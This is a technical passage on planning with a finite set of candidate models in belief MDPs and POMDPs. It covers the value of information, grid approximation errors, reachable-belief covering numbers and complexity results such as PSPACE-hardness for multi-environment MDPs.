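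Kaelbling et al. give an example whose optimal value function has finitely many pieces. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward gives 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After a door opens, the tiger is placed behind a random door and the game starts again. Starting from even odds, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. An agent that is nearly certain should open a door at once, so beliefs near the corners don't require longer and longer plans.

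The optimal value function is convex in the belief whether or not it has finitely many linear pieces, and convexity is useful to algorithms even without that finite structure. *Convex Is Back* (2025) builds convexity into deep reinforcement learning for belief MDPs.

### What a piece of information is worth

Because V_n is convex in the belief, free information never lowers the expected reward of a Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose the agent receives a signal about the true candidate before its next decision. Each possible signal leads to a posterior, and these posteriors average to the current belief b, so by convexity the average of V_n over them is at least V_n(s,b). This holds because the agent can always ignore the signal and follow the plan it already had. That plan's value is linear in the belief, so its average over the posteriors equals its value at b, and the agent will switch only to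 a plan it expects to do at least as well.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, define the value of information as this difference between the average value after the signal and the value without it. With two decisions left in the running example, the worth of taking the risky action first at b = 0.6 divides into three parts:

0.56 (reward now) + 0.6 (the last decision, made without learning) + 0.064 (improvement in the last decision) = 1.224.

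The improvement comes entirely from successes. After a success, which has probability 0.56, the agent takes the risky action, worth 0.714 at the new belief of 6/7, instead of taking 0.6. The trial gives up 0.04 in immediate reward and adds 0.064 in expected later reward, an example of the trade-off in Feldbaum's dual control.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, makes a similar comparison for any POMDP, between the Bayes-optimal planner and one that plans as if it would never see another observation. Wei shows that the Bayes-optimal planner's value estimate is at least as high for every belief and action. In the example, the second planner values the risky action at 0.56 + 0.6 = 1.16, below the 1.2 for playing safe, so it does not experiment.

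*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) studies the same trade-off in systems with continuous inputs and an unknown parameter. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) solves a small problem of this kind numerically on a grid of beliefs. The optimal inputs are larger than those of a reference rule that does not explore. They track the target less well at first but reduce later uncertainty, and they approach those of the reference rule as exploration becomes less valuable.

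If the agent were told the true model before the first of its two decisions, it would earn 1.6 under model 1 and 1.2 under model 2. At b = 0.6 the average is 1.44, which is 0.24 more than playing safe. The agent's own experiment gains only 0.024, a tenth of that, because the trial has a lower expected reward than playing safe and leaves only one decision in which to use the result. Being told the model in advance is therefore worth 0.216 more than experimenting. With an infinite horizon and γ = 0.9, playing safe forever is worth 6, knowing the model is worth 7.2, and the best policy without that knowledge is worth about 6.71, so learning recovers about 59% of the possible gain.

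If the controller were told the true model before acting, its expected value as a function of b would be the straight line joining V(0) and V(1). Because V is convex, it never rises above this line, so the line is an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. The value of each fixed plan is also a straight line in b, and it is a lower bound on V. Solvers often begin with the plans that are best at b = 0 and b = 1.

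Convexity implies that an agent is better off when it is more certain, but only on average over the corners of the belief space. Certainty in model 2, for example, is worth 1.2 with two decisions left, less than the 1.224 at b = 0.6, because model 2 is the worse model for the agent. Textbooks tend to explain convexity without this qualification. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for instance, writes that beliefs near a corner have high values. Kaelbling et al. describe the value function as a bowl, but add that the bowl may be tipped on its side.

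The guarantee also depends on the agent caring only about rewards from the system. In some problems the reward depends on the belief itself. Fehr, Buffet and colleagues, in *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions*, mention a museum monitoring system that earns a reward for each visitor it locates with enough certainty. Suppose the system needs 85% certainty and has 90%. Another look that will move it to 80% or 100%, with equal chances, halves its expected reward. This reward is not convex in the belief, so information can lower its expected value. Fehr and colleagues prove that for finite horizons the value function is still Lipschitz-continuous in the belief, provided the reward is, and they base their algorithms on this weaker property.

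### No bonus for exploring

The Bellman equation of the belief MDP has no separate reward for learning, but many practical methods add one. For example, active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, scores each action by how well its expected observations match the agent's preferences plus how much information the agent expects to gain. Wei shows that adding this information term makes the reward non-convex, so the agent may collect information at the expense of its task.

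In the running example, with one decision left at b = 0.6, the risky action is worth 0.04 less than the safe one, but the agent expects to learn 0.27 bits from it. An agent that values each bit at more than 0.15 takes the risky action, which is a mistake because it has no later decision in which to use what it learns.

Wei's main result is more favourable to the bonus. A planner that ignores its own future learning undervalues informative actions, and the bonus partly corrects this, in that it lowers an upper bound on the planner's shortfall from the optimum. But the proof assumes that each action yields at least 2 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With two candidates, an agent can learn at most 0.69 nats in total about which one is true, so the proof does not cover the running example. A planner that already accounts for its future beliefs does not undervalue informative actions,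 so it needs no correction.

### When the best policy stops experimenting

De Lara and Gossner proved that information has no value exactly when some action that is optimal now remains optimal after every possible signal. When one decision remains after a risky trial, a success raises the belief above the threshold of 2/3 only if it starts above 1/3, and a failure lowers it below 2/3 only if it starts below 8/9. Outside the range from 1/3 to 8/9, the trial's information has no value, however far it moves the belief, because it cannot change the last decision. Inside the range, its value rises from zero to 0.08 at b = 2/3, where the agent is indifferent between the two actions, and then falls back to zero. De Lara and Gossner also find that, in general, information is most valuable when it breaks a tie between actions.

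Between 1/3 and 4/7, the information has some value, but less than the reward the agent would give up to acquire it, so the agent does not acquire it with two decisions left.

Looking one outcome ahead is not always enough to decide whether to experiment. At b = 0.3, a single success raises the belief to only 0.63, so one trial could not change a final decision, but two successes in a row would raise it to 0.87. With γ = 0.9 and an infinite horizon, the agent should take the risky action at this belief because it is above the threshold of 0.276.

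The same threshold means that an optimal agent can stop learning before it knows which model is true. Suppose it starts at b = 0.6 with γ = 0.9. As soon as failures outnumber successes, the belief falls to 3/11 ≈ 0.273, just below the threshold, and the agent plays safe forever. If model 1 is true, this happens with probability 1/4, and the agent permanently abandons the better action. This is still the best it can do on average. Its final belief is also accurate, since model 1 is true in 3/11 of all the runs that end this way. A more patient agent makes this error less often. With γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.042, the agent gives up only when failures lead by three, and the probability of wrongly giving up when model 1 is true falls to 1/64.

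Economists found this effect in studies of pricing, which Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi review in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010). Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who follows an optimal policy over a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand. McLennan found in 1984 that the same can happen when the seller can choose any price in a range. McLennan's seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct, and where the curves cross, both predict the same chance of a sale. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so a seller who charges 1 learns nothing from any number of customers. McLennan showed that for some pairs of curves, the optimal prices converge to such a point with positive probability. The result depends on discounting, because a seller who values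 later sales less has less reason to give up revenue now to learn which curve is correct.

Controllers that plan for the worst case can also stop experimenting. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives one that adds a random term to its inputs while data are scarce and drops the term once it has enough data.

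## Why planning is tractable with few candidates

Exact backups produce finitely many alpha-vectors, but the number can grow very fast. For the finch problem, the maximum number per state rises from 64 with two decisions left to 16,384 with three and about a billion with four. Solvers discard most of these, but nothing guarantees that only a few will remain. A planner that accepts a small error can avoid this growth because it needs the optimal value at only a finite number of beliefs, and that number is modest when there are few candidates.

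### Nearby beliefs have nearby values

The total variation distance between two beliefs b and b' is

d = ½ Σ_m |b(m) − b'(m)|.

It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any group of candidates. With two candidates, it is the difference between the two probabilities of model 1. If every plan earns between 0 and Vmax under every candidate, then

|V(s,b) − V(s,b')| ≤ Vmax × d.

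The optimal values at two beliefs b and b' differ by at most Vmax × d, where d is the total probability that shifts from some candidates to others in moving from b to b'. Suppose the plan that is best at b is used at b' instead. In the worst case, it earns Vmax under the candidates that lose probability and 0 under those that gain it, so its expected value falls by Vmax × d. The best plan at b' does at least as well. Swapping b and b' gives the bound in the other direction.

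Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007), in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, prove the same result for discounted POMDPs in general. They let rewards range from −Rmax to Rmax and measure distance by the sum of absolute differences, which is 2d. Their bound is Rmax/(1−γ) times that distance. This equals d times the range of values, 2Rmax/(1−γ), so the two versions agree.

The argument compares the same plan at two beliefs, so the beliefs do not have to stay close as they are updated. In the two-action example, three successes in a row move a belief of 0.01 in model 1 to 0.39 and a belief of 0.02 to 0.57, which widens the gap from 0.01 to 0.17. But an agent with either belief gives three successes in a row a probability below 2%, so the wider gap has little effect on the expected value.

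### How rounding errors add up

A program can approximate the optimal values using a finite grid of beliefs, chosen so that every possible belief is within distance d of a grid point. For each visible state and grid point, it computes and stores an approximate value using the Bellman equation of the belief MDP, working backwards from the last decision. When an update leads to a belief off the grid, the program uses the stored value at the nearest grid point.

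Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, so that V_n lies between 0 and n. Let e_n be the largest error in the stored values with n decisions left. Each value that the program looks up for the next stage may be wrong by e_{n−1}, and rounding the belief adds at most (n−1)d. Averaging over next states and choosing the best action cannot enlarge these errors, so

e_n ≤ e_{n−1} + (n−1)d.

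There is no error with one decision left, because nothing follows it. Adding up the stages gives

e_H ≤ d × (1 + 2 + … + (H−1)) = d × H(H−1)/2.

The error grows with the square of the horizon because the program rounds at every stage, and each rounding can add an error proportional to the number of decisions left.

In the two-action example with two decisions left and b = 0.6, the risky action leads to a belief of 6/7 or 3/11. On a grid with steps of 0.05, the program rounds these to 0.85 and 0.25 and values the risky action at 1.2216 instead of 1.224. The error is about a tenth of the 0.025 that the bound allows, and the program still chooses the risky action. With steps of 0.25, it rounds 6/7 down to 0.75 and values the risky action at 1.188, so it wrongly chooses the safe action, which is worth 1.2. Interpolating between the two neighbouring grid points would give exactly 1.224 even on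 the coarse grid. In general, interpolation never underestimates the value, because the value function is convex.

Discounting shrinks the errors from later stages. Over an infinite horizon, they total at most γ Vmax d/(1−γ), plus the program's loss from stopping after finitely many stages. Without discounting or a last decision, the bound grows without limit. This is a real obstacle for POMDPs in general. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, cite a theorem of Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of eventually reaching a target state to within 1/3 for every POMDP.

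Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can do so to any precision if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Candidate-set problems with a prior meet this condition because the index of the true model never changes. When the agent stays in one part of the system for a long time, its actions there may distinguish the candidates, in which case it can become as certain as it likes about which is true. Otherwise, it can reach only finitely many beliefs there.

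### Counting the grid

A simple grid contains every belief whose entries are all multiples of 1/n. Each point divides n equal units of probability among M candidates, so the grid has C(n+M−1, M−1) points.

The same n gives a coarser grid when there are more candidates. *Quantization of Discrete Probability Distributions* (2010) treats this kind of rounding as a problem of covering the simplex. When M is even, a belief is farthest from the grid if every entry lies halfway between two multiples of 1/n. Each entry is then off by 1/(2n), and the total variation distance is M/(4n). Keeping that distance at 0.025 therefore takes more steps as M grows:

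| Candidates | Points with 20 steps | Largest distance to the grid | Steps needed for a distance of 0.025 | Points with that many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 0.025 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 1,771 | 0.05 | 40 | 12,341 |
| 8 | 888,030 | 0.1 | 80 | about 5.8 billion |

The program needs a copy of the belief grid for each visible state, so adding visible states multiplies the grid's size without raising its dimension, which the number of candidates sets. With 20 steps, the finch problem has 2 × 1,771 = 3,542 combinations of state and belief, and the version with 81 states and two experts has 81 × 21 = 1,701. A planner that ignored this structure and put a 20-step grid over all 162 state-model pairs would need about 2 × 10^26 points.

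Point-based value iteration, a standard approximate method for POMDPs, uses the same idea but stores an alpha-vector at each chosen belief instead of a single number. Each vector is the value of a plan the agent could follow, so the computed value never exceeds the true optimum, as *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) explains. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) gives an error bound proportional to the largest distance from any belief to the nearest chosen one.

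Kwon and colleagues apply this method to latent MDPs whose rewards are 0 or 1. With a grid of spacing ε, it finds a policy whose expected total reward is within about ε × H² of the optimum, in time of order

ε^(−O(M)) × H × S × A,

where S and A are the numbers of visible states and actions. The H² comes from the same build-up of rounding errors as above. For a fixed M, the time is polynomial in the horizon, the size of the problem and the accuracy. It is exponential in M, and exact planning is hard in the worst case once M can grow.

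The horizon also affects the running time through ε. If the horizon doubles, ε has to shrink to a quarter to keep the same total error. Because the grid has M−1 dimensions, it needs about 4 times as many points with two candidates, 64 times as many with four and 16,000 times as many with eight. These figures are based on the guaranteed error bound, and the actual error can be much smaller, as in the two-action example.

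### Beliefs the agent can reach

A grid over the whole simplex includes many beliefs that the agent will never hold. Hsu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a POMDP by the covering number of its reachable beliefs, the smallest number of balls of radius δ needed to cover every belief the agent could reach from its prior.

The algorithm searches forward from the prior through the possible actions and outcomes. If it reaches a belief within δ of one already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses the earlier value instead of searching further. Discounting limits how deep the search has to go, and the covering number limits how many beliefs it has to expand at each depth. The running time grows roughly with the square of the covering number.

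In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. To guarantee an error of at most 0.5, the search must go 36 decisions deep and may merge only beliefs that differ by less than about 0.0014. The interval from 0 to 1 fits about 720 beliefs with that spacing. But because the belief depends only on the difference between successes and failures, an agent that starts at 0.6 can reach at most 71 different beliefs within those 36 decisions, and the program can evaluate all of them exactly.

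This measure was developed to explain why point-based solvers handled the Tag benchmark much more easily than its 870 states suggest. In Tag, a robot chases a moving target through 29 grid cells. The robot sees its own position but sees the target only when they share a cell. Although the reachable beliefs span at least 860 dimensions, the belief has at most 30 non-zero entries for any one position of the robot. A cover therefore needs at most 30 × (30/δ)^30 points, far fewer than if the exponent were 870. Tag is not a candidate-set problem, because the target moves, but the same calculation gives at most S × (M/δ)^M points for a problem with S states and M candidate models.

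Hsu and colleagues also show that if the agent's beliefs never have more than k non-zero entries out of M, a cover needs at most on the order of M^k × (k/δ)^k points. The exponent is k, so a long list of candidates is manageable if the agent never gives non-zero probability to more than a few of them at once. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports tests on several small benchmarks, where the covering number predicted difficulty far better than the number of states did.

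Under an optimal policy the agent may visit even fewer beliefs, but a planner cannot easily use this without already having the optimal policy. Hsu and colleagues prove that approximating the optimal value is NP-hard even when the beliefs visited under an optimal policy have a small covering number. Given a suitable cover of those beliefs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the right beliefs, which practical solvers try to do by sampling.

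Another way to shrink the problem is to merge similar beliefs permanently. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) does this for Bayes-adaptive MDPs, reinforcement learning's term for belief MDPs over unknown models. The merged problem has fewer states, and the agent may also need fewer steps in it to resolve its uncertainty. But merging too many beliefs produces a solution that works poorly in the original problem.

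### Outcomes that only eliminate candidates

The number of reachable beliefs is finite when the candidates are deterministic. Each candidate then predicts a single next state for every state and action, so the likelihoods in Bayes' rule are all 0 or 1. An observation either rules a candidate out or leaves it in, and the remaining candidates keep their relative probabilities from the prior. The belief therefore depends only on which candidates survive, so M candidates give at most 2^M − 1 possible beliefs for each visible state. With eight candidates that is 255, compared with 888,030 points on the 20-step grid. A program can list these beliefs and solve the problem without rounding them.

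*Contributions on complexity bounds for Deterministic Partially Observed Markov Decision Process* (Vessaire, Chancelier and colleagues, 2023) studies deterministic POMDPs more generally. If a problem has X states, of which k are possible at the start, the agent can reach at most (1+X)^k beliefs. An earlier bound by Littman had X in the exponent instead of k. Any fixed sequence of actions splits the k starting possibilities into at most k groups, so T steps with A actions lead to at most about k × A^T beliefs, which can be a smaller bound over a short horizon.

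Their example is a water tank that a manager empties over 100 steps while the price of water changes. The manager knows how much water leaves the tank, but knows only that the starting volume is one of 41 values, from 260 to 300 units. A gauge shows which two marks the water level lies between. Each possible starting volume is in effect a deterministic candidate, so M is 41. These candidates have about 2 × 10^12 non-empty subsets, but the manager can reach only 64,400 beliefs. A gauge reading can only cut off the lower or upper end of the range of possible starting volumes, so at most 861 ranges are possible. Combining these ranges with the different amounts of water already removed gives the 64,400 beliefs.

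The same shortcut does not work when outcomes are random. In principle, a planner can make any finite-horizon problem deterministic by treating every future random event as already fixed but unknown. Vessaire and colleagues point out that the number of initial possibilities then multiplies with every step, so the problem usually becomes much larger. With random outcomes, a belief can also take infinitely many values over an unlimited horizon. However, the set of candidates not yet ruled out still never grows. The solver in *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (2025) relies on the deterministic version of this fact, which ensures that a limit on the size of the initial belief also holds for every later belief.

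Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016), in *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, avoid planning over beliefs. Their POMDP-lite model covers candidate-set problems and also allows hidden variables that change deterministically. At each step, their algorithm averages the candidates under the current belief and solves the resulting ordinary MDP as if the belief would never change. Because this ignores the value of learning, the algorithm also gives each action a bonus proportional to the expected change in the belief. After acting, the agent updates its belief and replans.

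Chen and colleagues prove that the algorithm is close to Bayes-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps, provided that the bonus for an action never increases over time. Deterministic candidates suit the proof well, because trying an action once in a state reveals everything that state-action pair can reveal. When outcomes are random, the bonus can increase. In the two-action example the bonus is proportional to b(1−b), so a failure that moves the belief from 6/7 to 0.6 nearly doubles the bonus. The proof also requires a much larger bonus than the one that worked best in the experiments, so it does not cover the tuned algorithm.

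The experiments show that planning can work well even with many candidates. In RockSample, a robot on a 7 × 7 grid must work out which of eight rocks are worth sampling, so there are 2^8 = 256 candidates. POMDP-lite scored 21.0, close to the 21.5 of a leading solver that plans over beliefs in advance, while planning with the averaged model and no bonus scored 15.1. In the largest version of Battleship, with about 10^20 states, POMDP-lite scored 127.1 and the averaged model without a bonus scored 122.6. The bonus matters less there, probably because every shot gives information whether or not the agent is trying to learn.

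### The Wumpus experiment

Hunt the Wumpus is a computer game with deterministic rules and an unknown map. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012) uses a version with a 4 × 4 cave. The agent starts in a corner, and the wumpus, which eats anyone who enters its cell, is equally likely to be in any of the other 15 cells. Each of those cells also has a 0.2 probability of containing a deadly pit. The agent smells a stench next to the wumpus and feels a breeze next to a pit, but neither clue gives a direction. It has one arrow. The reward is 1 for killing the wumpus and −0.01 for every other step, and a missed shot or the agent's death ends the game with no further reward. The agent has only one life, so it cannot learn from a fatal mistake.

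In *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains*, Brunskill (2012) reduced the number of possible pit cells in the wumpus world from 15 to 8. With 15 places for the wumpus and 2^8 arrangements of pits, this leaves 3,840 possible worlds. A grid over beliefs about that many candidates would be infeasible, but the agent doesn't need one because its belief depends only on which cells it has visited and what it sensed in each. Each of the 16 cells is either unvisited or has one of four combinations of stench and breeze, so the agent can hold at most 5^16, or about 1.5 × 10^11, different beliefs. Good play reaches only a small fraction of these, because the agent has to move between adjacent cells and has a reason to finish early.

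Brunskill gave the problem to APPL, a freely available POMDP solver, and asked for a policy within 0.001 of the Bayes-optimal value. The policy scored 0.656 on average. The method proposed by Sorg and colleagues scored 0.478, a statistically significant difference. Their method plans with the averaged model and adds a bonus that grows with the variance of the candidates' predictions under the current belief. Sorg and colleagues had noticed that this bonus sometimes made the agent go on locating pits after it had found the wumpus.

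The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Sorg and colleagues had reported 0.508 for the same method on the original version, which has 15 possible pit cells. A cave with fewer possible pits should be easier, so the lower score in Brunskill's test may partly reflect where the eight cells were placed or differences in implementation.

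## Why planning becomes hard as candidates multiply

The wumpus planner handled 3,840 candidates because the game's deterministic rules keep the number of reachable beliefs small. Probably no planner handles every candidate set as well. Chadès and colleagues proved that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the number of candidates is unlimited, so in the worst case it is as hard as the same problem for general POMDPs.

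### What PSPACE-complete means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input. P contains problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for everything in NP. It is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for everything in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists expect that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard or PSPACE-complete problems.

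Planning is in PSPACE because a program can go through the possible histories one at a time, storing only the current history and a running total for each of its steps. This assumes that the horizon is not vastly longer than the description of the problem. The difficulty is the time this takes, since two actions with two outcomes each give 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, histories of 20 steps.

### Questions as actions

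Chadès and colleagues proved that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE by translating a PSPACE-hard problem into it. Conitzer and Sandholm studied this other problem, called State Disambiguation, in 2003. An agent must find out which of several equally likely worlds is the real one by asking at most N questions. Each answer is compatible with some of the worlds, and the agent receives one chosen uniformly at random from the answers compatible with the real world. The agent receives a reward of u(θ) if it ends up certain that the world is θ, and nothing if it remains uncertain. The task is to decide whether some strategy for choosing questions has an expected reward of at least G.

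The translation works as follows:

| State Disambiguation | Hidden-model MDP |
|---|---|
| Possible world | Candidate model |
| Question | Action |
| Answer | Visible state |
| Claim to know the world | One extra action for each world |
| Limit of N questions | N decisions, then one more to name a world |
| Target G | Threshold for the expected total reward |

If θ is the true candidate, the answer to each question is drawn uniformly from the answers compatible with θ. Asking a question gives no reward. After the last question, naming the true candidate earns u(θ), and naming a wrong one incurs a penalty equal to the largest value of u over all candidates. Naming a candidate earlier also incurs a penalty, so the agent waits until it has asked every question.

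Suppose there are four worlds, each worth 1, and two questions. The first question separates worlds 1 and 2 from worlds 3 and 4, and the second separates worlds 1 and 3 from worlds 2 and 4. The translated problem has four candidates, four answer states plus a starting state, and six actions. An agent that may ask both questions starts with a belief of 1/4 in each world. After the first answer it has a belief of 1/2 in each of two worlds, and after the second it is certain, so it earns 1. An agent that may ask only one question must choose between two equally likely worlds, and naming either earns 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 on average. The values in State Disambiguation are also 1 and 0, so the two problems have the same answer for every positive target G.

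The published proof needs two repairs. First, it sets the probability of an answer to 1 divided by the number of all answers to the question, including incompatible ones. In the example, each question would then lead to its only compatible answer with probability 1/2, so the probabilities would not sum to one. Second, the penalty for a wrong name can be too small. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, each worth 1, and a single question whose answers are "world 1 or 2" and "world 2". World 1 always produces the first answer, and world 2 produces either with probability 1/2. The agent becomes certain only if it hears the second answer, which has probability 1/4, so State Disambiguation gives a value of 1/4. After the first answer, though, the belief in world 1 is 2/3, and naming world 1 earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The translated problem therefore has a value of 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

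The two repairs are an extra action that names no world and gives zero reward, and a penalty large enough that guessing is never better than taking that action. If a question has at most p answers, N answers can raise the odds between two worlds to at most p^N, so a penalty of p^N times the largest u(θ) is enough. This penalty has only about N log₂ p more binary digits than the largest u(θ), so the translated problem is still short and the theorem holds.

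A hidden index that never changes therefore does not make the worst case easier. The translated problem has almost no dynamics of its own, since the visible state only records the last answer. The hard part is choosing which question to ask next, given all the answers so far. The difficulty also depends on the answers being random. If the world determined every answer, each world would produce a single path through any given plan. A plan would then need to cover at most M paths, and a program could check its value in polynomial time, so the problem would be in NP.

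### Policies that must succeed under every candidate

Results on the version without a prior, which comes from system verification, show more precisely how the difficulty depends on the number of candidates.

*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) proves that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a single policy can reach a goal with probability one under every candidate. The proof starts from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which is to decide whether logical formulas such as "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)" are true. Here x and y are each true or false, and the formula is true because y can always be the opposite of x.

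The translation creates one candidate for each clause, so the example has two. The system goes through the variables in order, setting each "for every" variable at random and letting the agent set each "there is" variable. Candidate m reaches the goal if the settings make clause m true. The agent does not know which candidate is correct, so to be certain of reaching the goal it has to make every clause true, whatever the random settings are. It can do so exactly when the formula is true.

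This result also covers planning with a prior. Bordais and Raskin point out that a policy whose average success probability over a prior is one must succeed with probability one under every candidate with positive prior probability. Because the translated problems have a finite horizon, they also give a second proof, independent of State Disambiguation, that deciding whether the Bayes-optimal value reaches a threshold is PSPACE-hard.

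Successful policies may also need a lot of memory. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct a problem with 2n candidates, arranged in n pairs. In round i, the system moves to state a or state b. Under one member of pair i it always moves to a, under the other it always moves to b, and under every other candidate it moves to each with probability 1/2. Each round therefore rules out one member of its pair, and n candidates remain at the end. The agent then has n chances to name the true one. It can be sure of success only if it remembers exactly which candidates remain, and there are 2^n possible sets. With 20 candidates it needs at least 1,024 memory states, and with 40 it needs more than a million.

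For some goals the agent can get arbitrarily close to certainty but never reach it. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two decks of cards. The first is missing one of its 52 cards. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before naming the missing card. Once it has seen all 51 others, which takes about 230 draws on average, it is certain. In the second deck, one card appears twice. After many draws, the card drawn most often is probably the duplicate, but no number of draws makes this certain.

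The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a suitable policy exists. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer every case.

| Requirement | Two candidates, or any fixed number | Any number of candidates | POMDPs in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with probability 1 under every candidate | polynomial | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete (exponential time unavoidable) |
| Reach the goal with probability as close to 1 as desired under every candidate | polynomial | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
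| Reach the goal with given minimum probabilities under every candidate | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard | undecidable |
| Reach a given average reward over a finite horizon | NP-hard | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Raskin and Sankur proved the polynomial results for two candidates. Chatterjee and colleagues extended the second row to any fixed number of candidates and proved that the problem in that row is PSPACE-complete in general. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) extended the first row to goals about which states the system keeps visiting forever and which it eventually stops visiting. For POMDPs, such goals are undecidable even when the required probability is 1. The unchanging index helps when the agent has unlimited time because ruled-out candidates stay ruled out, so an algorithm can solve the problem for small sets of candidates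 first and use the results for larger ones.

The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues for the first row takes time proportional to 2^M times a fixed power of the number of states. With 10 candidates the factor 2^M is 1,024, and with 30 it is about a billion. This row depends only on which transitions are possible, so candidates that allow the same transitions count as one. If all the finch experts thought that both Low and High could follow every action, the four forecasts would reduce to a single candidate. Suilen also shows that deciding whether a policy can meet a much weaker requirement, a positive probability of success under every candidate, is no harder than answering the same question for an ordinary MDP, because the agent can choose at random among policies that each suit one candidate.

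### Why two candidates can already be hard

The NP-hardness results are compatible with the earlier finding that a grid over beliefs gives a near-optimal policy in polynomial time when M is fixed, because the grid method's running time depends on how precise the answer must be.

Raskin and Sankur's proof uses the Product-Partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal products. The list 2, 3, 6 can be split this way because 2 × 3 = 6. The problem is NP-hard even if none of the numbers is large.

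An inspector has n rounds to find a fault, which is either type 1 or type 2. In round i, the inspector uses test a or test b. Test a misses a type 1 fault with probability 1/v_i, where v_1, …, v_n are given numbers, and always misses a type 2 fault. Test b misses a type 2 fault with probability 1/v_i and always misses a type 1 fault. The search ends early if a test finds the fault. The probability that a type 1 fault escapes is the product of 1/v_i over the rounds that use test a. For a type 2 fault, it is the product over the rounds that use test b.

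These two probabilities multiply to 1/V, where V is the product of all the numbers. If the inspector considers both types equally likely, the average chance of escape is at least 1/√V, because the average of two positive numbers is never below the square root of their product. The average equals 1/√V only if the two probabilities are equal, which requires a split into groups with equal products. For 2, 3 and 6, each type escapes with probability 1/6 if the inspector uses test b in the first two rounds and test a in the third. A program that could decide whether the best average chance of success is at least 1 − 1/√V would therefore solve Product-Partition. The same holds if the inspector must achieve this probability for each type separately.

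(Raskin and Sankur's version makes getting through all n rounds the goal. An agent could then toss a coin at the start to choose between always using a and always using b, and would succeed with probability above 1/2 under both candidates, whatever the numbers. Reversing the goal, as here, makes the proof work for policies that randomise.)

With 30 numbers of about 10 each, 1/√V is about 10^−15, so a program would have to calculate the value to more than 15 decimal places. With two candidates, each extra decimal place makes the belief grid about ten times larger, so the grid would need more than 10^15 points. The input grows by only a few symbols per decimal place. The grid method's running time is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, but exponential in the number of digits needed to write ε. A finch manager who wants the value to within 1% can easily use the grid.

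Bordais and Raskin proved a similar result for approximation when goals have no time limit. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the best success probability in time polynomial in the number of digits of precision, even with two candidates and a prior, and even if the transition probabilities are not extremely small. Their algorithm follows the belief until some candidate's probability is negligible, gives that probability to another candidate, and continues with one candidate fewer. Each such change affects the value by no more than the probability moved. When only one candidate remains, the problem is an ordinary MDP. The algorithm needs polynomial memory if the transition probabilities are not extremely small, but can still take exponential time.

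### Lists that grow by multiplication

Candidate lists are often long because separate uncertainties multiply. If the agent is unsure about k yes-or-no facts, each combination of answers is a candidate, so M = 2^k. The eight rocks of RockSample give 256 candidates. Van der Vegt and colleagues mention guessing a password, which has 10,000 candidates if it is a four-digit code. Suilen mentions Mastermind, which has 1,296 candidates with four pegs and six colours, and Minesweeper, which has about 1.5 × 10^11 on an 8 × 8 board with 10 mines.

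The finch manager's list could also grow this way. The manager could treat the chance of a High population next year as a separate unknown for each of the eight combinations of state and action, instead of assuming that one of four complete forecasts is right. With five possible values for each unknown, there would be 5^8 = 390,625 candidates. Chadès and colleagues note that a larger set is more likely to include a model close to the truth, but that a manager with few observations of a threatened species will struggle to tell many models apart. They recommend including one model for each management option, so that the manager can still identify the best action.

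When the candidates are the 2^k combinations of k binary facts, the agent can sometimes store k probabilities instead of 2^k. If the facts are independent under the prior and each observation depends on only one of them, they remain independent under the posterior, so the agent can update one probability at a time. In RockSample, each sensor reading concerns a single rock, so with eight rocks, eight probabilities describe the belief over all 256 candidates.

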